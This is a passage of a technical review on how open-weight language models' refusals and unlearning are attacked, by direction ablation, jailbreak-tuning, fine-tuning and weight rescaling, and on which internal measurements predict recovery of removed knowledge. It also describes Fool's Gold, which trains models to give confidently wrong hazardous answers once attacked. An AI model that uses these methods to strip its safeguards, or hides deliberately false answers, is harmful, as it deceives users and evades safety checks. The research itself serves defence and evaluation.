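The attack in this study re-estimated the direction on the defended model, as an informed attacker would. Truong measured a refusal score, which is higher the more a model tends to refuse. On Gemma-2-9B, ablation lowered the score from 7.1 to −16.0 without the defence and from 7.2 to −1.3 with it. This difference is large, but the defence also cut the model's accuracy on maths word problems from 56% to 34%. On Llama-3-8B, the attack lowered the undefended model's score only from 10.0 to 5.7. Arditi and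 colleagues had ended nearly all of that model's refusals by removing one direction, so the attack was probably weak here, and the defended model's score of 7.8 is weak evidence that the defence works. The paper's harmful-answer rates also seem to come from models that had not been attacked.

INSEP tries to shrink the difference that the attacker measures. For each layer, Brugere and colleagues project activations onto the difference in means and compute

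d = (harmful mean − harmless mean)² / (harmful variance + harmless variance)

Training lowers d on whichever prompts are currently easiest to separate, while other terms train the model to keep its original refusals and ordinary answers. In tests on eight models, where attackers chose their own prompts, layer and strength, INSEP had a better average score than six other defences. Brugere and colleagues write that every earlier defence of this kind had faced at most one type of ablation attack, but Muhamed and colleagues had tested DDO against three.

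A model that still refuses harmful requests must somehow distinguish them from harmless ones. A low d means only that the two groups overlap along one line. They could still differ along other lines or in how widely they spread. Brugere and colleagues describe an existing attack that matches the spread of the two groups as well as their means, but it was not among the five they ran. Taking a low d as proof that the weakness is gone would repeat the mistake of trusting the logit lens on RMU.

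### Wrong answers after the attack

*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) assumes that the attacker will remove refusal, and trains the model to give wrong answers when that happens. Training alternates between the model as released and the same model with its refusal direction ablated. In the released state, the model learns to keep its original refusals and its usual behaviour on harmless prompts. In the ablated state, it learns to give fluent answers with a critical detail wrong. The training code re-estimates the refusal direction every 100 steps.

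An experiment on Qwen3-14B shows that training can make a behaviour appear mainly after a model is attacked. Russinovich trained the model to open its answers with a harmless marker word, either with the ablation running or without it. After training with ablation, the probability of the marker was 0.5% in the released model and almost 100% after a fresh attack. After training without ablation, but with the same safeguards on released behaviour, it was 78% before the attack and 0.1% after it.

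The full defence starts with supervised training on false answers. Russinovich then attacks the current model, samples 16 answers to each prompt, and uses DPO to make the flawed answers more likely than the usable ones. Neither stage was sufficient on its own.

He tested the method on requests about chemical and biological hazards, running a new attack on each finished model. A judge model checked three to seven critical elements in every answer. It recorded a fatal flaw if the procedure would fail as written and a layperson would not know why. The table shows the share of answers with fatal flaws after the attack.

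| Model | Undefended | Fool's Gold |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 90% |
| gemma-4-31B | 2% | 86% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45% | 73% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 7% | 65% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 6% | 62% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 10% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14% | 20% |

Seven of the eight models reached between 51% and 90%. Qwen3.5-9B missed the 40% threshold that Russinovich had set in advance. The undefended controls are essential for interpreting these figures, because gpt-oss-20b got nearly half its answers wrong with no defence. An expert who didn't know the judge's verdicts confirmed 86% of the fatal flaws the judge had found, but also found fatal flaws in about 40% of the answers it had passed. Correcting for both kinds of error roughly halves the estimated benefit.

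This defence doesn't show up in a conventional attack success rate. The answers are detailed and confident, so a classifier that checks only for compliance counts the attack as almost 100% successful.

### Recovering the correct answers

Fool's Gold leaves the model's knowledge in place, so an attacker can ask the same question many times and assemble an answer from the most common version of each detail. With 64 samples per prompt, this method produced a fully usable answer on two of 24 prompts (8.3%) for the defended Qwen3-14B, compared with 18 of 24 for the undefended model. The defence largely failed on Qwen3.5-27B, where the same method succeeded on 62.5% of prompts.

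Agreement between samples also did not reliably show the attacker which answers were correct. On a larger set of 74 prompts, 15 of the answers assembled from Qwen3-14B looked decisive enough to accept, but 10 of those contained a false critical detail. An attacker who could check every proposed detail would do much better, recovering usable answers on 41.7% of the 24 prompts.

Russinovich tested a wider range of informed attackers than the developers of ART or DDO did. Five other versions of direction removal left 91–96% of Qwen3-14B's answers fatally flawed. He also looked for a direction that carried the false answers themselves, but removing the best candidates improved the results by at most about 9 points more than removing random directions did. Reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance left more than half the answers flawed.

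The defence creates its own internal signature. A simple classifier trained on labelled examples of the attacked model's activations could tell flawed answers from sound ones very well. An attacker could filter out the flawed answers by keeping only 12.5% of all answers. However, filtering can't supply details that the model never gets right, and it didn't help much in assembling complete answers.

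Russinovich did more damage with outside information, by fine-tuning the attacked Qwen3-14B on answers to 100 hazardous questions. The answers came from a public model of another family, and someone had already removed that model's refusals. After the fine-tuning, the share of answers with fatal flaws fell from 83% to 30%, and the share of critical details that were correct rose from 16% to 38%. An undefended model given the same fine-tuning also got 38% of critical details correct, so much of the recovery came from the new data rather than from uncovering knowledge already in the model.

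The easiest way around the defence is to jailbreak the released model with a prompt instead of removing refusal. The false answers depend on the attacked state, which such a prompt doesn't produce. When tested with these prompts, the defended Qwen3-14B refused only 1.7% of the time, and 19% of its other answers had fatal flaws, about the same as without the defence. Fool's Gold therefore protects only as well as the model's ordinary resistance to prompts, which was poor on this model. Like DDO and refusal aliases, it is also useless if the original weights are public.

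### The risk of deliberately wrong answers

A procedure that fails can still be hazardous. In a check of 448 answers, the judge rated 6.9% of those from defended models as potentially more hazardous than the correct procedure, compared with 1.3% of the flawed answers from undefended models. It gave the same rating to 8.8% of the false answers written for training. Russinovich screened such examples out during training for only one of the eight models, and does not claim to have made the falsehoods reliably safe.

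The false answers also spread beyond the subjects of the training data. On Qwen3-14B, they appeared in replies to other harmful requests that call for a procedure. Answers to harmless questions were less affected, though the effect varied by model. On a test of ordinary laboratory protocols, the attacked models lost an average of 3 percentage points of accuracy, and gpt-oss-20b lost about 10. Before any attack, the defended gpt-oss-20b already gave specific wrong values about 5 percentage points more often than the original model.

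These false answers may reach people other than the attacker. Someone can remove a model's refusals and share the result, and others who download it to avoid needless refusals would have no way of knowing that some answers were false by design. A safety tester who removes refusals to measure a model's capabilities might also underestimate them, although multiple-choice tests would still reveal hazardous knowledge because the defence does not change those scores. Someone could also use the same training method to hide misleading behaviour in a model for malicious purposes. Russinovich has not released any of the defended models, and writes that a release would need a warning that altered copies may give confident false answers.

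## How well internal measurements predict recovery across many models

Researchers are more likely to publish an internal finding that led to a successful attack than one that did not, so published case studies probably make internal analysis look more reliable than it is. A fairer test is to measure many safeguarded models in the same way, attack all of them, and check how well the measurements predicted the results.

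### Predicting one attack from another

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 attacks on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B that had unlearned hazardous biology. Sixty-four of these were training snapshots, eight from each of eight unlearning methods, including RMU, circuit breakers, RepNoise, ELM and TAR. The other was TAR's public model. Five of the attacks changed only the prompt. The other six tampered with the model by perturbing its token embeddings, perturbing activations at one layer, pruning weights, fine-tuning on harmless text, or fine-tuning on biology papers in one of two ways.

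Che and colleagues recorded how much each of 11 attacks raised every model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions. They then used principal component analysis to look for a few underlying quantities that could summarize all 11 results. Three components explained 89% of the variation, so someone who knows how a model fares under a few attacks can roughly guess how it will fare under the rest. They take this as a sign that different attacks exploit related mechanisms.

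The choice of attacks and models probably exaggerates the pattern. The results of the five prompt attacks correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.97, so they were largely redundant. Snapshots from the same training run also resemble each other, and every model came from Llama-3-8B. The components summarise attack results, and the analysis does not link them to anything inside the models.

Fine-tuning gives a fairly reliable upper bound on how much prompt attacks can raise accuracy. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks raised accuracy at least as much as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute also contributed a private prompt attack, whose details most of the team did not know. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models.

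Predicting the exact success of the best prompt attack is harder. Predictions from a regression on the results of four prompt attacks had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual success, and mixing in tampering attacks raised the correlation to 0.83. The variation explained rose from about 59% to 69%.

After Che and colleagues accounted for each model's WMDP score, success on WMDP only weakly predicted performance on a separate biology evaluation from the Institute, except for pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text. They also tested nine models whose safeguards rely on refusal. Tampering success had no clear correlation with the success of ordinary prompt attacks, but it correlated well with that of a private multi-turn attack. Nine models are too few to settle whether tampering predicts prompt attacks.

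The study also shows that a damaged model can easily be mistaken for a robust one. The best attack on TAR raised its accuracy only from 28% to 36%, whereas a single training step on 64 passages of harmless biology raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. But the TAR model scored 1.2 out of 10 for conversation, compared with 7.8 for the original model.

### When every model fails the worst case

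In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine tampering attacks on 21 open-weight models, trying 40 configurations of each attack on each model. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B defended with methods including ReFAT, circuit breakers and TAR. For these, the researchers used the weights released by the defences' developers. They scored harmful answers from 0 to 1, and counted an attack only if it lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test by no more than a tenth.

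For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74. The most severe attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model on harmful examples written in the style of a jailbreak prompt.

This result limits what an internal measurement could predict. If all the safeguards fail in the worst case, no measurement can identify ones that hold. A measurement could still predict how long an attacker has to search or train, or which attack will work best, but a pattern found in one family of models may not carry over to another. Hossain and colleagues compared the tamper resistance of base models with that of versions trained further after pretraining, and found differences in opposite directions for Llama-3 and Qwen3.

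The choice of harmfulness test also matters. Across the tampered models, increases in the main score had correlations of only 0.54 to 0.71 with increases on three other safety tests.

### Activation fragmentation

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, proposed a measurement that needs no attack, no text generation and no copy of the original model. They take a question about a subject, such as Harry Potter, and write an anonymised version with the identifying names replaced. They then subtract the activations:

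Δv = h(question) − h(anonymised question)

The subtraction should cancel what the two questions share, such as grammar, and leave what the model associates with the subject. If the model knows the subject, the differences from many questions should point in similar directions. If it doesn't, they should scatter, which Peleg and colleagues call activation fragmentation. To measure it, they divide the questions into ten batches, find the average direction in each, and compute

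fragmentation = 2 − 2 × (average cosine similarity between the batch directions)

The score is 0 if all ten directions are the same and 2 if they are all at right angles to each other. Some related measures use the entropy of the differences, which is higher when the differences spread over more dimensions. Others apply the same ideas to the activations themselves instead of the differences.

In all ten chat models tested, fragmentation was higher for TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, than for questions about Harry Potter. This may not be only because the models don't know the invented authors. The Harry Potter questions share one fictional world and its names, whereas TOFU covers 200 unrelated authors, so its differences might scatter even in a model that knew them all.

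Predicting recovery is a harder test. Peleg and colleagues applied five unlearning methods to three models and three subjects, which gave up to 45 unlearned models, and ran four attacks on them. The table shows which measure best predicted recovery under each attack. The correlations compare rankings, where 1 means identical order and −1 means reversed order.

| Attack | Best predictor | Correlation with recovery |
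|---|---|---|
| Giving examples in the prompt | Fragmentation | −0.51 |
| GCG prompts | Similarity of plain activations | −0.51 |
| Steering activations | Entropy of the differences | +0.48 |
| Membership inference (guessing whether a text was in the training data) | None was significant | – |

A correlation of 0.5 accounts for about a quarter of the variation in rank. A bigger problem is that the correlations change sign between attacks. Models with more scattered activations showed less recovery from examples in the prompt but more from GCG and steering. Disrupted geometry, which Peleg and colleagues suggest developers treat as grounds for confidence, would therefore be reassuring about the first attack but worrying about the other two.

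Putting examples in the prompt recovered almost nothing from any model, so the best prediction for fragmentation concerns small differences between failed attacks. GCG recovered nothing from Llama-3 under any unlearning method, so part of the GCG correlation may only reflect the difference between Llama-3 and the other model families. Searching layer by layer, the researchers found much stronger correlations of −0.85 for GCG and −0.89 for examples in the prompt, but these come from 11 and 15 models respectively and are the best of many combinations of layer and measure. The four attacks did not include fine-tuning or directional ablation, the two that matter most for open weights.

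### How close the answer is to the output

The best results so far come from measuring how easily an unstated answer can be read from a model's later layers. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a variant of the logit lens that first passes an activation through a linear approximation of the remaining layers. They asked each model about authors targeted for unlearning, kept the questions on which it no longer gave the name, and checked whether part of the name was among the lens's ten highest-ranked tokens. Their score, J-Access, is 0 for a model that never trained on those authors and 1 for the original model.

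They measured 398 public models made with eight unlearning methods. The median score was 0.69, and 73% of the models scored significantly higher than a model that had never learned the material. The median for RMU was 0.88, even though Łucki and colleagues had found almost nothing when they examined an RMU model with the ordinary logit lens. The two studies used different models and data, but noise that hides knowledge from one lens may not hide it from another.

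Song and colleagues then fine-tuned a sample of the models on questions about some of the forgotten authors and tested them on questions about the rest. They gave the same training to a model that had never learned any of the authors, to see how much of the gain came from new learning. J-Access had a correlation of only 0.35 with the amount recovered, but −0.70 with the number of training steps needed, meaning that models whose answers lay closer to the output tended to recover faster. J-Access could not predict which individual facts would return.

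J-Access also stopped predicting recovery once it became a training target. When Song and colleagues trained models to lower J-Access during unlearning, the scores fell but fine-tuning recovered more than before, because the training had made the answers undetectable to the lens without removing them.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports a similar correlation for hazardous knowledge. Across 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, it found a rank correlation of 0.65 between how much unlearning changed the model's internal structure on the target material and how much accuracy fine-tuning restored. Fine-tuning restored 27 points of accuracy after RMU and 30 after Adaptive RMU, so Adaptive RMU's stronger noise did not protect against fine-tuning.

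Part of this correlation arises because the study measures recovery in accuracy points. A checkpoint that unlearning barely changed has lost little accuracy, so it has little to regain. Measuring recovery as a share of the lost accuracy would correct for this. The study's second measurement, of structural change on general text, is probably more useful. Checkpoints with a large change on general text also regained little, because they had stopped working properly, so this measurement can distinguish a robust model from a broken one.

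A measure can also be useful if its results hold up after further training. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) compared 20 measures on this basis. Its own measure, which copies activations between models to see whether they still carry an answer, scored 0.90 out of 1 for stability under relearning. Measures of word overlap in the output scored between 0.06 and 0.20, because a little training brought the answers back. The internal measure's stability suggests that it already reflected the hidden knowledge, though it doesn't show how much training an attacker would need.

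### Six unlearned checkpoints

The informal study that found a clean refusal direction in only one of six unlearned models is a useful record of failed predictions. It used versions of Llama-3-8B and began with the idea that refusal might be hiding the unlearned knowledge. If so, ablating the refusal direction should bring the knowledge back.

The clean direction came from ILU-RMU, a version of RMU with extra training meant to help it survive later fine-tuning. Ablating the direction reduced refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0% but did not raise the model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, and the confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 points. In the plain RMU model, the best direction removed only some of the refusals. A model trained to say "I don't know" had already stopped refusing most harmful requests before any ablation, and the other three models wrote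 text too garbled to judge.

The null result suggests that refusal and unlearning are separate mechanisms in ILU-RMU, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. WMDP's multiple-choice scoring bypasses refusal, so removing refusal was unlikely to raise the score.

The author then tried two other attacks. The first ablated the difference in means between the original and unlearned models, and the second fine-tuned each model on school maths problems, which contain no biology. The table gives the recovered shares, which for the second attack were calculated from the study's accuracy figures.

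| Unlearning method | Direction removed | Fine-tuned on maths | MMLU before either attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 57% | 92% | 62.5% |
| ILU-RMU | 61% | 61% | 65.3% |
| NPO | 64% | 48% | 54.6% |
| NPO with ILU | none confirmed | 37% | 54.7% |
| "I don't know" training | 19% | 14% | 47.3% |
| GradDiff | none confirmed | 59% | 24.9% |

For four of the models, ablation and fine-tuning led to the same conclusion about whether much could be recovered. In the other two, no useful direction was found, but fine-tuning still recovered much of what had been removed. GradDiff's result is hard to interpret because its MMLU score started at the level of guessing and rose by 30 points during the maths training, so much of its biology recovery may be general repair of the model. The gains in the two NPO models are also doubtful because these models wrote incoherent text.

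### Neurons that hide an answer

In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for a more general sign of concealed knowledge. Suppose a neuron adds 5 to a model's score for some answer. Unlearning could reduce that 5 to zero, or leave the neuron alone and train another one to subtract 5. The output is the same either way, but in the second case, later training that disturbs the second neuron can bring the answer back. Yang and colleagues call these subtracting neurons spurious unlearning neurons.

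To tell the two cases apart, they estimated each neuron's influence on the forgotten answer:

influence = activation × gradient of the answer's probability with respect to that activation

A neuron with a positive value supports the answer, and one with a negative value suppresses it. They compared the values before and after unlearning facts about celebrities. For most unlearning methods, suppression grew considerably more than support shrank.

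They then added a penalty to an existing method, gradient difference, to discourage new suppression during unlearning. This should force the resulting method, SSIUU, to remove the support instead. To test it, they fine-tuned unlearned versions of a 3B Llama model on 10% or 30% of the forgotten facts, or on ordinary instructions. The table shows accuracy on forgotten facts left out of the fine-tuning. Before the attack, this accuracy was zero for every method.

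| Method | After training on 10% of the facts | After training on 30% | After ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68% | 73% | 17% |
| Gradient difference | 48% | 55% | 33% |
| DPO | 32% | 47% | 15% |
| NPO | 18% | 19% | 19% |
| RMU | 53% | 76% | 14% |
| SSIUU | 15% | 14% | 13% |

The comparison between gradient difference and SSIUU is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the internal feature and recovery fell. The penalty also helped on a 3B Qwen model, where it lowered accuracy from 28% to 5% after retraining on a tenth of the facts and from 43% to 29% after retraining on three tenths. But on Llama, NPO did almost as well as SSIUU even though NPO doesn't use the penalty. The percentages also seem to come from a few dozen questions or fewer, so small differences between methods mean little. An attack that deleted the suppressing neurons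 would test the explanation more directly than retraining.

SSIUU and J-Access were both used as training targets, with opposite results, and only later fine-tuning attacks showed which approach had worked. The results may differ because J-Access rewards a model for making answers unreadable, which the model can do by adding something on top of them, while SSIUU penalises that kind of addition.

### What a probe can show

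A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. If it can still recognise unlearned material, the activations must carry some trace of it. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) tested how well such a trace predicts recovery.

Researchers trained a very small model, with 810,496 parameters, to recite one secret sentence. Editing a single attention head then lowered the probability of the secret from 1 to about 0.0001, but a probe still identified the secret with 100% accuracy. The secret returned after one step of training the edited model directly on it.

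The probe score and the recovery measurement are both weak evidence that the probe predicted recovery. Rupa and Andy point out that with only one secret in each model, the experiment's design pushes the probe to a perfect score. Their table also lists two steps to recovery for the unedited model, which could already recite the secret, so the step count is too crude to compare models. The table has no figure for a model that never learned the secret, so it can't show how much of the recovery was new learning. When they fine-tuned the edited model on background text without the secret, the secret's probability stayed below 0.3% for 50 steps. The edited model, with the same perfect probe score, therefore recovered the secret immediately under one kind of training but not under another.

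A probe can also detect information the model doesn't use. In Pythia-70M, a small public language model, Rupa and Andy trained a probe to recognise memorised passages, such as software licences, that were not in the probe's training data. They ablated the direction the probe relied on at one layer, which removed most of its advantage at that layer. The model kept reciting the passages, however, and its average probability for each memorised token fell by at most about 11%.

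A failed probe is weak evidence that knowledge won't return, even weaker than a successful probe is as evidence that it will. Rupa and Andy trained Pythia-70M to remove the difference that the probe read. A new probe at the last layer then scored 0%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so 0% means the probe got every label backwards, and reversing its answers gives 100%. An auditor who took the low score as proof of erasure would have been wrong. Rupa and Andy recommend reporting either the accuracy or one minus the accuracy, whichever is larger.

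Even with the sign corrected, a different probe may succeed where the first one fails. The training had targeted activations at the last token, and a probe that averaged over all tokens still reached 91% to 96% accuracy in the middle layers. When Rupa and Andy also targeted the averages, the same kind of probe fell to about 55% in those layers. But the best nonlinear classifier reached 79% at one of them, and the final layer could still be read with 93% accuracy.

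In the small model, one intervention, setting the embeddings of the secret's tokens to zero, reduced the probe to chance performance. The table of relearning times includes an embedding edit, apparently the same one, after which the model relearned the secret in two steps.

### Fine-tuning that teaches the answers

These comparisons all depend on a reliable measure of recovery, and Feng and colleagues argue that the usual measures can count new learning as recovered knowledge. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on questions about other invented authors rose significantly. The model could not have known anything about them, so it must have learned patterns that the questions share. An unlearned model could improve in the same way without recovering any knowledge.

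Feng and colleagues make a similar argument about optimised prompts. The prefix that Łucki and colleagues used against RMU was 100 tokens long, enough to hold about 1,500 bits of information. Feng and colleagues estimate that the correct answers it produced amount to about 1,430 bits, so in principle the prefix could contain them. But Łucki and colleagues optimised the prefix on fewer than ten questions, and it's hard to see how it could have picked up answers to more than a thousand others.

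Feng and colleagues' experiment is more persuasive. They trained a 1B Llama model on the WMDP biology test until it had memorised the answers, then used seven questions to optimise a prefix on that model. The same prefix raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that the prefix added knowledge to the model, but it may instead have helped the model use what it already knew. Either way, the prefix raised the score by about 14 points in a model that had never undergone unlearning, so a gain of that size in an unlearned model doesn't prove that unlearning hid any knowledge.

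Relearning also took fewer examples when the attacker's data had the same format as the unlearning data. An optimised prefix nearly restored the original accuracy when evaluators read off the most probable answer letter, but helped little when the model had to write out its answer. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend attacks that add as little new information to the model as possible, and tests that include the open-ended writing a real user would want.

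For attacks that train the model, the most useful check is a comparison with a model that never had the knowledge, which Song and colleagues used as their control.

### Questions answered with a letter

WMDP's multiple-choice format causes a separate problem for safeguards that work by refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova et al., 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on the WMDP questions, once with the four options and repeatedly without them. Llama almost never refused when it had to choose a letter, even on questions it refused most of the time in open-ended form. It also answered those questions correctly about as often as questions it never refused.

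The cause was the instruction to reply with only a letter. Llama's refusals usually begin with "I", and on questions it usually refused, adding this instruction cut the probability of that first word from about 0.5 to 0.05. The cosine similarity between the model's activations and the refusal direction was about 0.11 on the open-ended questions, compared with 0.035 on the multiple-choice versions and 0.03 on harmless prompts.

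To test whether choosing a letter actively blocks refusal, Epifantsev and colleagues switched off the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.64, and the probability of starting a refusal rose from under 0.01 to 0.05. Switching off random heads had little effect. This supports their explanation for Llama, but most of the refusal did not return, and the same test in Qwen produced almost no refusal.

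Removing the refusal direction had almost no effect on which answer letter the models chose, although neither model had gone through unlearning. The null result for ILU-RMU is therefore expected with this scoring method, whatever role refusal played in that model's conversations. WMDP accuracy can show whether an attack has restored knowledge, but a safeguard based on refusal needs a test in which the model can refuse.

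A model can also pick the correct letter without giving a usable answer. The six-checkpoint study examined what the RMU and ILU-RMU models wrote on questions they got right only after ablation. The explanation supported the chosen answer in 40% to 47% of cases. In the rest, the text contradicted the answer, made no sense or gave no support for it. On questions these models had answered correctly all along, the figure was 60% to 63%, so some of the confusion came from unlearning rather than the attack. The samples were small, but they suggest that a recovered share of 60% on WMDP can correspond to much less recovered knowledge.

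## Data filtering and the internal signs of a durable defence

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) proposed that a developer has really removed a capability if restoring it would take about as much effort as creating it in a model that never had it. Applying this standard requires a comparison with a model that never learned the material, rather than a fixed number of training steps. The most direct way to meet it is to leave the material out of training.

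### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text filtered to remove hazardous biology. To build the filter, they used another model to extract 6,178 technical terms from papers on hazardous subjects, then flagged every document that contained at least two of them. The strong filter removed all flagged documents, which made up 8.4% of the main training data and 9.4% of the data for a shorter final stage. A weaker version sent the documents flagged in the final stage to a trained classifier, which cleared nearly half of them. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used in training.

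WMDP's biology questions are a poor test of whether a model lacks biology knowledge, because always picking the longest answer gets 46% of them right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. They also ran a second test in which the model rates each answer separately, so it can't compare the options. Random guessing would score 25% on both the remaining questions and the second test.

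| Model | Multiple choice, shortcut questions removed | Answers rated separately | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weaker filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The strongly filtered model does no better than guessing on the second test, but it scores ten points above guessing on multiple-choice questions, perhaps because general biology is enough to rule out some options. Some hazardous text also got through the filter, since the list of terms missed about 2% of hazardous papers in a check. The filtered models are therefore close to models that never had the knowledge, but not perfect examples of them.

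### Resistance to long fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on 24,453 papers about hazardous biology, including the papers on which WMDP's questions are based. Two passes through the papers took about 10,000 steps, covering 305 million tokens, and 17 hours on two GPUs. They fine-tuned unfiltered models protected by circuit breakers in the same way, with and without additional adversarial training. The filtered models resisted the attack more than ten times longer than the unfiltered ones. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia, which contains little of the suppressed material, quickly undid the circuit breakers but did not improve the filtered models' scores.

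This comparison comes close to applying Google DeepMind's standard. If circuit breakers had removed the knowledge, restoring it should have taken about as much training as teaching it to a filtered model, but it took far less.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, since an attacker who can run a hundred steps can usually run thousands more. They expect attackers to have more trouble getting the training data. Creating the WMDP questions and papers cost over $200,000, and collecting truly dangerous material would probably require more expertise.

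Filtering offers little protection when the attacker supplies the information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, filtered and unfiltered models both did well. Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt that contained the abstract. (Someone who can find the right passage may not need the model's help to read it.)

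Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. Other groups that filtered toxic and harmful text from training data found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned one such family of models, the filtered versions weren't consistently harder to corrupt. They suspect that a model can learn to be rude or compliant from almost any text, whereas technical facts appear in only a few documents. If so, filtering can't replace refusal training.

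They also trained filtered models on false versions of the hazardous papers, to teach them wrong information as well as withhold the correct information. This often raised the models' WMDP scores, possibly because text that only sounded like biology helped them guess.

### The same model at a higher learning rate

Rosati and colleagues included the strongly filtered model in their February 2026 sweep, which compared earlier defences with SpecDef. At one learning rate, its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions rose only from 40.8% to 47.6% in 510 steps. At three times that rate, it reached 61.8% in about 126 steps. The attack on TAR took 66 steps at both rates, so filtering protected the model for longer than TAR did, but for far fewer than 10,000 steps.

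Part of the difference comes from the attacker's data. O'Brien and colleagues trained on papers, while the sweep used WMDP questions. Training on questions teaches a model the test's format and patterns as well as the subject. The sweep also kept the shortcut questions, and the 47.6% reached at the lower rate is close to what a model could score by always choosing the longest answer. Shortcuts are less likely to explain the 61.8%, because three larger models that were given only the answer options scored between 50% and 55%.

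The 61.8% score is also not a restoration in the usual sense, because O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored only about 53% on the full set of questions. The sweep did not include the unfiltered model, so it cannot show how much faster the same training works when the model already has the knowledge.

Learning rate matters too. O'Brien and colleagues used only one learning rate, between the two in the sweep. Rosati and colleagues got the filtered model past 60% in around 200 steps at the sweep's lower rate by averaging gradients over many more examples. They suggest that filtering may leave a model with obfuscated gradients, an effect Athalye and colleagues had found in image classifiers. The test does not establish this, because if every step used the full 160 examples, the attack used about ten times as much data as the original 510 steps, and the extra data alone could have made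 the difference.

### Changing the speed of recovery without changing the model

In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues published the missing comparison in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They fine-tuned the filtered and unfiltered models in the same way, using 1,173 WMDP questions for training and 100 for testing. They also tested a simple change to the weights that does not alter a model's answers at all.

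Attention compares tokens by multiplying vectors called queries and keys, each produced by its own weight matrix. If an attacker multiplies the query weights by 8 and divides the key weights by 8, every product stays the same, but training behaves differently, as if the two matrices had separate learning rates. Suppose a query of 2 and a key of 3 give a product of 6. After rescaling, they are 16 and 0.375, so raising the key by 0.1 adds 1.6 to the product instead of 0.2. The gradient for the key is also eight times larger, so one step of plain gradient descent on the key changes the product 64 times as much as before. A step on the query changes it one sixty-fourth as much.

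| Model | Query weights multiplied by | Steps to 60% on training questions | Final accuracy on test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 125 | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 42.7% |
| Filtered | 1 | 150 | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 125 | 54.0% |

Without rescaling, filtering looked effective because the filtered model's test accuracy was about 15 points lower than the unfiltered model's. Rescaling the filtered model closed more than half of that gap. Rescaling the unfiltered model made it train more slowly than the filtered one, even though the rescaled model had lost no knowledge.

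The paper goes too far in concluding that the tamper resistance O'Brien and colleagues measured consists of "simply artifacts of the parameterization". An attacker would choose the fastest version of each model, and the fastest filtered version tested still finished six points below the fastest unfiltered one. That gap is uncertain, since it rests on three runs and 100 test questions, but it doesn't show that filtering has no effect. The researchers also didn't multiply the unfiltered model's query weights by 8, which might have sped it up as well. Results from 293 steps of training on questions can't explain away the gap that O'Brien and colleagues found after thousands of steps on papers. The slowed unfiltered model does show that slow recovery under one attack is not evidence of missing knowledge.

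### No small set of directions to remove

Removing one direction per layer completely undid RMU, so one possible sign of a durable defence is that removing any small set of directions fails to restore the behaviour. This rules out some of the attacks that take the least effort, but little else. In the study of six unlearned checkpoints, for example, ablation was no use against the GradDiff model, but fine-tuning still raised its score.

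The sign can also mislead in the other direction, because an activation attack can raise the score of a model that has little hidden knowledge to reveal. O'Brien and colleagues attacked the filtered models with activation perturbations optimised on 32 questions. The perturbations were surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions but failed when the models rated answers separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack found a general strategy for answering multiple-choice questions.

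Researchers know little about how a real lack of knowledge appears inside a network. O'Brien and colleagues list this as an open question and released their models partly so that others could study it. An analyst could compare a filtered and an unfiltered model of the same design to check whether a proposed sign of erasure appears in the filtered one.

Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, treat concentration as an opportunity for the defender. Their method, LOCUS, pairs each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic and swaps activations between them in both directions. This identifies components that the model needs for the hazardous answer and components that are enough to produce it. In Qwen3-8B, the top 20% of components accounted for about 58% of the measured effect, with a long tail behind them. LOCUS then finds the directions that best separate the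 paired questions, sets aside those that ordinary tasks also use, and reduces the chosen matrices' response to the rest:

W′ = W(I − λQQᵀ)

The columns of Q are the directions to suppress, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the edit. Further training then weakens other routes to the same answers, while avoiding changes that would hurt performance on ordinary tasks.

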